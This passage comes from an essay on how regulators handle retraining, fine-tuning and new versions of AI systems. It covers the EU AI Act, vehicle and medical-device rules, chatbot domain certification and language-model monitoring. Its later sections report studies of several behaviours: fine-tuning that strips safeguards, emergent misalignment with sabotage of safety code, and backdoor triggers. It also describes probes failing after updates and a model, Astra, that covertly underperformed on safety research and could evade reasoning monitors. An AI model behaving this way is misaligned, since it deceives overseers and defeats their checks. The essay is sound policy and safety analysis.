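Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's plan, but the FDA reads a plan before authorising it and can send back one that is too vague. A provider that assesses itself could write "periodic retraining to improve accuracy" and treat almost any change as planned. A market surveillance authority might disagree,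 though perhaps only after something had gone wrong.

For unplanned changes, the definition is circular in the same way as Regulation 156. To learn whether retraining affects compliance with the accuracy requirement, the provider has to measure accuracy again.

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A company that modifies one may become the provider of the modified model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at modifications that use one third of the computing used to train the original. If the company can't find out that figure, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations for models classed as posing systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for others.

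Very little fine-tuning comes near this threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning all its parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is 1/50,000 of the threshold. The threshold is easy to apply and spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it measures computation, not how much the model's behaviour has changed.

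The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Under the original Act, the duties for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, so a provider has to check the Act as amended before relying on the original dates.

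Whatever the date, the original Act covers most high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A provider that wants to stay outside the rules therefore has a reason not to update an old model, even one that needs fixing.

### One retrained network under each regime

Suppose engineers retrain an approved network on the old data plus 50,000 new examples, without changing its structure or its stated domain or purpose. Depending on the regime, the network might detect pedestrians, read scans, find runways or rank job applicants. The table shows what each regime would require for this change, and what it would require if the company also enlarged the domain.

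| Regime | Does retraining alone need a new check? | Who decides first | When | If the domain or purpose also grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN and EU type approval | If it affects the approval | Manufacturer, subject to audit | Before release | Authority decides what approval is needed |
| California permit | Not on the permit's terms | Manufacturer | After release, if problems appear | New permission first |
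| US federal vehicle law | No | Manufacturer | After release, by recall | Still no |
| FDA, without a plan | If it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Manufacturer | Before release | New submission for a major change of use |
| FDA, with a plan | No, if the plan lists it and the new version passes | FDA, when it authorises the plan | Before the retraining | Outside the plan if the intended use changes |
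| EU aviation | Yes, as a minor or major change | Design organisation, under approved procedures | Before use | Approval of the design change first |
| EU AI Act, high-risk | If unplanned and it affects compliance | Provider | Before release | New assessment if the purpose changes and nobody planned it |

Rules nearly everywhere except US federal law involve an outside body when a company enlarges the domain, but only aviation rules reliably do so when it retrains the model. Yet retraining is the change most likely to make existing evidence out of date, because it may alter every output. When a company adds a district to an unchanged system, its results from the old districts remain valid.

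I suspect regulators treat domain changes and model changes so differently because an official can read two versions of a written domain and see what changed, but can't do that with two sets of weights. Whoever holds the weights also has to run the tests, and in most of these regimes that is the company. The difference in who decides is therefore smaller than it looks. Even where an authority makes the final decision, it usually learns of an update only because the manufacturer concluded that it should be reported.

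### For and against approving changes in advance

The best argument for approving updates in advance is that people get hurt while a fix waits for review. Suppose a fault injures one person every 20 days across a fleet, and an outside review takes 60 days. Three people are injured during the review. Suppose also that 2% of updates introduce a new fault that injures 20 people before the company withdraws them, and that the review would catch half of those updates. The review then prevents 0.02 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.2 injuries on average. With these invented figures, the review would have to take less than four days to prevent more injuries than the delay allows.

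The same calculation favors review for routine improvements. If an update prevents only one injury every 1,000 days, a 60-day wait allows 0.06 injuries, while the review still prevents 0.2. The argument from speed therefore supports a fast route for urgent fixes, though companies sometimes apply it to everything they release. The argument is also weaker when the company can restrict the system in the meantime. Waymo limited its cars' exposure to floods on the day of the San Antonio incident, and cars kept off flood-prone roads don't need the software fix urgently.

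A plan also makes the company set its pass mark before it sees the results. A team that has spent four months on a new model will be tempted to accept 89% when the pass mark is 90%, and that is harder to do once the company has filed the mark with the regulator.

But under an advance plan, the regulator approves behaviour that nobody has yet seen. It can read the tests but not the results, so a fault that the tests don't cover will pass. If Waymo's August release had gone through an advance plan with scenarios for pedestrians, junctions and collisions, it might well have met every criterion and still driven past school buses. An ordinary review could have missed the fault too, but a reviewer who has the new version can at least try situations that the plan left out.

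Repeated use weakens a plan in two ways. If a version that is not good enough has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and engineers try ten such versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data. It should also compare each version with the one the regulator originally authorised. If each version is instead compared with the last and may be one percentage point worse, five permitted updates can lower a device's performance from 90% to 85%.

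The Dutch proposal for vehicles would go further than the FDA's plans, since an authority would assess how a company manages its models without needing to re-approve each update. Safety would then depend heavily on that assessment. Waymo had twelve release criteria, a steering committee and a safety board when it approved the August release, and an auditor would probably have judged that process favourably. The FDA's plans are easier to defend because they specify the changes and set a measurable result for each. For a car, such a plan might authorise a retrained cone detector in advance, provided it finds more cones and does no worse on a fixed list of other tasks, including waiting for school buses. A new method of predicting what everyone on the road will do would still need the authority's approval first.

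## Language models: fine-tuning, new versions and new uses

An advance plan for a cone detector can include a fixed list of tasks on which performance must not get worse, because a car's software has a limited number of jobs. The developer of a large language model can't list everything people will ask of it. The model may draft a contract in one conversation and suggest a diet in the next, and the ChatGPT figures showed how much requests change within a year.

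### Whether a general-purpose model can have an operating domain

One answer is that the domain belongs to each deployment and not to the model. Nobody approves a camera for use in San Francisco, only the car that carries it. Likewise, an airline that builds a customer-service assistant on a general-purpose model could define a domain with three parts:

- users, who must be customers logged in to their own accounts
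- tools, which let the assistant look up a booking, change a flight or refund up to €200
- tasks, which cover only questions about that customer's trips

Limits like these can be stricter where mistakes do more harm. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that medicine and aviation demand strong guarantees that other uses may not need. Agents are language models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) proposes that researchers who claim an agent copes with new situations should have to state the domain and the kind of task, such as moving objects inside a house.

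The objection is that no list can cover open-ended language and agent work. The driving example with ten attributes had about 10 million combinations. There are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token messages with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Most are gibberish, but the rest include far more situations than anyone could describe. An agent that makes 20 calls to ten tools can choose among 10²⁰ sequences, and an email it reads during the task may contain instructions from a stranger.

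I think the first view is right about users and tools, and the second is right about tasks. Ordinary software can enforce a limit on tools. If the refund tool rejects anything above €200, the assistant can't issue a larger refund however the request is worded, although it might issue ten refunds of €200 unless the software also limits the total. A task limit such as "questions about the customer's trips" is as vague as "heavy rain". If a customer asks whether travel insurance covers a missed flight, the assistant has to decide whether the question is inside the domain.

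The system also needs a safe action to take at the edge of its operating domain. *Agentic Large Language Models* recommends designing agents to ask for clarification or abstain when they are uncertain. This is easier for a chatbot than for a car, which could block a motorway by stopping. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's database may leave it unusable, so the agent needs the equivalent of a car's minimal risk condition.

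### Certifying that a chatbot stays on topic

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, propose a mathematical guarantee for the limit on tasks. Let M(y | x) be the probability that a system gives the answer y to the prompt x. An atomic certificate for one answer states that

M(y | x) ≤ ε_y for every possible prompt x.

"Every possible prompt" includes any prompt an attacker designs to get round the safeguards. A domain certificate applies one limit, ε, to every answer in a forbidden set F. For a health chatbot, F might contain advice on tax fraud.

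Their algorithm, VALID, gives a system such a certificate by adding a small "guide" model G, which engineers train only on text from the permitted domain:

1. The large model L proposes an answer y to the prompt x.
2. The guide calculates G(y), the probability that it would have written y itself. It never sees the prompt.
3. The system accepts the answer if log₂[L(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ kN, where N is the number of tokens in the answer and k is a threshold that engineers choose.
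4. Otherwise the large model tries again. After T rejected proposals, the system declines to answer.

The resulting bound is

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

The system accepts y only if L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so a single attempt can't return y with a higher probability than that. With T attempts, the probability is at most T times that limit. Neither limit depends on the prompt x, so an attacker can't raise them by rewording the prompt.

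In an example from the paper, the large model gives every token a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 if the answer is on topic and 0.01 if it isn't. The logarithm in step 3 is 1 per token for the on-topic answer and 3.3 for the off-topic one, so a threshold of k = 2 accepts only the on-topic answer. With a single attempt, the bound for a 20-token off-topic answer is (2² × 0.01)²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸.

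Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. In the medical test, the large model had 8 billion parameters and the guide had only 184 million. They set the threshold so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic answers. In all three tests, 95% of off-topic answers then had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰.

Stricter limits make the system reject more correct answers. Without a certificate, the large model scored 73.4% on a medical benchmark. Counting only the correct answers that the system would also accept lowered the score to 66.7% with ε = 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with ε = 10⁻¹⁰.

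The certificate limits each wording of a forbidden answer separately, so its limit on all the wordings together is much looser. Emde and colleagues suggest an ε of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. That is about 315 million requests a year, so even if every request were an attack, a particular wording would appear at most about once in three years. But if 1,000 wordings give the same forbidden advice, the guaranteed limit for all of them together is 315 a year. The real number of wordings is much larger. The researchers accept that nobody can list every answer in the forbidden set F, so they certify the system against a finite sample.

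### What happens to the bound when the large model changes

The bound depends on the threshold, the number of attempts, the length of the answer and the guide's probability, but not on the large model. A company can therefore replace or fine-tune the large model and keep the certificate, as long as it doesn't change the guide or the settings. The Simplex architecture has the same advantage, since its checker doesn't depend on the controller's weights.

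Step 3 must use the new model's own probabilities, so a company that rents its model needs the provider to supply them. Both models must also divide text into the same tokens. An update that changes the vocabulary would require a new guide and therefore a new bound.

A model update may leave the bound valid but make the service useless. Suppose a better model gives each token of a good answer a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.1, and the guide still gives it 0.05. The logarithm rises from 1 to 3 per token, so a threshold of 2 now rejects the good answers too. With a threshold of 3.5, the system accepts them, but the bound on the 20-token off-topic answer weakens from about 10⁻²⁸ to about 10⁻¹⁹. In the medical test, the researchers had fine-tuned the guide on the large model's answers, so it may suit a replacement model less well. After an update, engineers don't need to prove the bound again,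 but they need to measure how many good answers the system rejects.

VALID also doesn't certify that an answer is correct. A guide trained on medical text may assign "take twenty tablets" nearly the same probability as "take two tablets". Emde and colleagues say their guides may fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. Because the guide doesn't receive the prompt as input, it can also accept an answer to the wrong question. In their example, a tax chatbot may correctly answer "Once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due, then give the same answer when asked how often to shower.

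In the terms used for cars, VALID helps keep the system inside domain D but gives no failure rate R within that domain. It is even less useful for an agent, because the same command to delete a file can be right in one folder and disastrous in another.

### How fine-tuning weakens safeguards

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning on harmless data can undo part of that training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and then sent them harmful requests. The share of requests that received a clearly harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Deliberately fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples removed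 most of its safeguards and cost less than $0.20.

Those models are several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. But the result shows why a customer can't assume that a fine-tuned model will perform as the original did in testing, even if nothing in the new data concerns safety.

Fine-tuning can also cause harmful behaviour on subjects unrelated to the new data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. When asked selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when users in the training examples asked for flawed code to use in a security class,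 so the code alone didn't cause it.

Follow-up studies found the effect in other settings:

- Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and even a model with half a billion parameters showed the effect.
- MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training. It later tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials.
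- Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, traced the effect to particular patterns inside the model. A few hundred harmless examples were enough to reverse it.

The last result is encouraging, but a company will apply the remedy only if it discovers the problem. A company that fine-tunes a model to write code would naturally test the code the model writes, but to find emergent misalignment it also has to ask the model about subjects other than code. Change-impact analysis gives little help in choosing those questions because it needs separate parts to trace a change through.

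Restricting the deployment to its domain helps in some cases. An airline's assistant with VALID would be very unlikely to tell a customer that AI should enslave humans, because a guide model trained on airline conversations would assign that answer a tiny probability. VALID would do little for a medical chatbot that had learned to give bad medical advice, because that advice is on topic.

### Whether probes and filters still work

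Many developers add monitors to catch what the model's own safeguards miss. One kind of monitor, a probe, is a small classifier that reads the model's internal numbers, called activations, and scores each prompt for something like harmfulness. The system raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes often detect problems earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read text. But each probe depends on one version of the model, as the boxes around a runway detector's features do.

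Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, updated the models in twelve ways and retested the original probes. The main measure was how often a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The table shows how often this rate fell by at least 5 percentage points, and how often it ended below 70%, which Duan counted as a failure.

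| Update | Drop of at least 5 points | Below 70% afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three types) | 1–3% of tests | 0% |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes through a small set of added weights | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA, which does this on a quantised model | 54% | 14% |

The frequency of such drops also depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, 57% of tests of the probes for private information showed a drop, compared with 8% for those that distinguished safe from unsafe requests. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that the information was still in the model but fine-tuning had moved it away from where the old probe measured. Duan repaired the failing probes without new labels in all 111 cases that needed it, by matching the new activations to the old ones on the same prompts.

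Duan sensibly recommends checking probes again after any fine-tuning, but the measure in the table can miss a serious fault because it depends only on how the scores rank the examples. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept that threshold when they replaced the model. They made 18 comparisons on 16 public model updates. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet the ranking measure never changed by more than 0.6 percentage points, and Duan's criteria would have passed the probe in all 18 comparisons.

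Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, so a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average flags 1% of them. If an update raises the score of every prompt, harmful or harmless, by 1.3 standard deviations, the ranking stays the same, but the old threshold flags 15% of harmless prompts. On a service with a million harmless prompts a day, false alarms rise from 10,000 to about 150,000 a day.

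The false-alarm rate on harmless prompts at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The fall may be more dangerous, because operators notice a surge in false alarms sooner than a monitor that flags too little. Shire and Kim could restore the 1% rate by scoring stored harmless prompts with the new model and setting a new threshold. This needs no new labels, but engineers need labelled harmful examples to measure how many harmful prompts the probe still catches.

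Duan notes that filters that read only the text of prompts and answers are easier to reuse because they don't depend on a particular model's activations, but their record doesn't fully carry over to a new model. Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful answers, and fine-tuning raises the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer from 0.3% to 16.1%, as in the Llama 2 experiment. Even if the filter is just as good on the new model's answers, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer past the filter rises from 0.015% to 0.8%, more than fifty times as high. A safety case based on tests of the filter but not the new model would not account for this increase.

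### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

A new version can be safer in one respect and worse in another. The table compares two OpenAI models from 2026.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Going beyond the authorised target when a task is very hard or impossible | 48% of cases | 0% |
| Work on safety research compared with similar other work | Essentially no gap | About 10% of graded items completed, against 16% |
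| Saying that it may be in a test | Less often | Much more often |

The first row comes from a test without the safeguards used in the public product, which OpenAI built after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall to break security and safety restrictions. A customer that kept Sol because it had already tested that model would have missed this improvement.

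The second row comes from OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026). The model, Astra, did worse on coding tasks described as safety research than on matched tasks described as capabilities research, and it didn't say so. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thinks it would arguably have been right for the model to refuse many of the tasks openly. Its monitors mostly missed the hidden drop. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful answers, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

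A regression test based on Sol's known faults would not have covered this gap, because Sol essentially didn't have it. Waymo had the same problem with school buses, but its engineers could at least trace the fault to two parts of the software.

Astra's reasoning also became harder to monitor. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second system can monitor that text for problems. OpenAI concluded, mainly from tests that instructed Astra to evade such monitoring, that it could do so under adversarial conditions. A safety case that relied on reading Sol's reasoning would therefore be weaker for Astra, even though Astra broke fewer restrictions.

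The third row concerns the tests themselves. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported that Astra mentioned that it might be in a test much more often than Sol did, and that the outside evaluator Apollo Research doubted what its own results could show. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use. If it passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the 3/n rule supports a failure rate below 0.3%. If it wrote that it suspected a test in 900 of them, only the other 100 are good evidence about ordinary use, and the limit rises to 3%. Even that limit may be too low, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

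This problem did not arise in the runway study, because the detector gave the same output for an image regardless of how the researchers planned to use it. A developer can make tests more realistic or study behaviour after release, but it then has to find failures among ordinary conversations, where nobody has labelled the right answers.

### When developers test again

The largest developers publish frameworks for when they will reassess the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. These frameworks don't cover everyday reliability. In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show they comply with the AI Act.

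| Framework | Regular reassessment | Change that prompts another |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Risk Report every 3–6 months | Public release of a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Deeper tests from time to time | Each deployment the framework covers |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Regular tests of the most powerful models | A possible exceptional gain in capability |
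| EU code of practice | Updated report every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Good reason to think the safety justification no longer holds |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* states that the company will not publish a Risk Report with each new model. A smaller release may not be covered until the next report, which includes every publicly available model. Under the policy, Anthropic compares a new model with those whose risks it has already analysed in public, not just with the previous release. This prevents a series of small, unexamined gains from adding up to a large one. Models that Anthropic uses only internally can also prompt a separate analysis if their risks are much higher than those of earlier models.

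Testing more often isn't always better. Anthropic originally promised to test every three months. It says it finished one round three days late and then extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed tests (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, also aimed for tests at fixed intervals, after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The version in the table has no such figures.

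OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies on automated tests that can keep pace with frequent releases, and on deeper tests that check the automated ones still work. It covers a small update if the gain in capability is unexpectedly large. This is circular in the same way as the rules for updating cars, because OpenAI has to test an update to know whether the framework covers it. Quick tests on every release reduce the problem, but they detect only the capabilities they measure. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

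Gains in capability are a reasonable trigger for reassessing risks like biological weapons, which depend on what a model can do, but a poor trigger for reassessing the faults described above. A model can lose its safeguards through fine-tuning without becoming more capable, and Astra's hidden fault was a drop in performance on safety research.

The EU code has a broader trigger. A developer must update its report if further training, new tools or more computing per answer materially changes what the model can do or tends to do. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must update the report before release. The code also calls on the developer to explain why the model's risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would fail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises how the company follows the code, includes this step. Together, these requirements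 come close to a certificate with stated assumptions, although the developer still judges which changes are material.

### Who checks a customer's fine-tuned model

OpenAI's framework treats the decision to offer fine-tuning as a possible reason for a new assessment. The company therefore assesses the service but doesn't promise a full assessment of every model customers make with it. Anthropic's triggers concern models that Anthropic itself deploys and don't single out customers' versions. Under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, a customer takes on a developer's duties only after using about a third as much computation as the original training, far more than any of the fine-tuning experiments above needed.

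A small fine-tune can therefore change a model's behaviour without triggering a new assessment under any of these rules, unless the product falls under another law, such as the one on medical devices. Full tests for every customer would be impractical, because a developer with 10,000 fine-tuned models can't ask biologists to examine each one.

The developer could instead run a short automatic comparison, sending 300 harmful requests to each model before and after fine-tuning. At the rates from the Llama 2 experiment, the number of harmful answers would rise from about one to about 48, an increase too large to be explained by chance. The customer would have to add tests of its own domain, because the developer doesn't know the airline's refund rules.

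Both sets of tests can still miss a fault that someone has hidden. In one version of their experiment, Betley and colleagues trained the model to write flawed code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. The model then gave harmful answers to other questions mostly when the phrase was present, so a test that left it out would have found almost none. Customers therefore also need to know who supplied their training data and what is in it.
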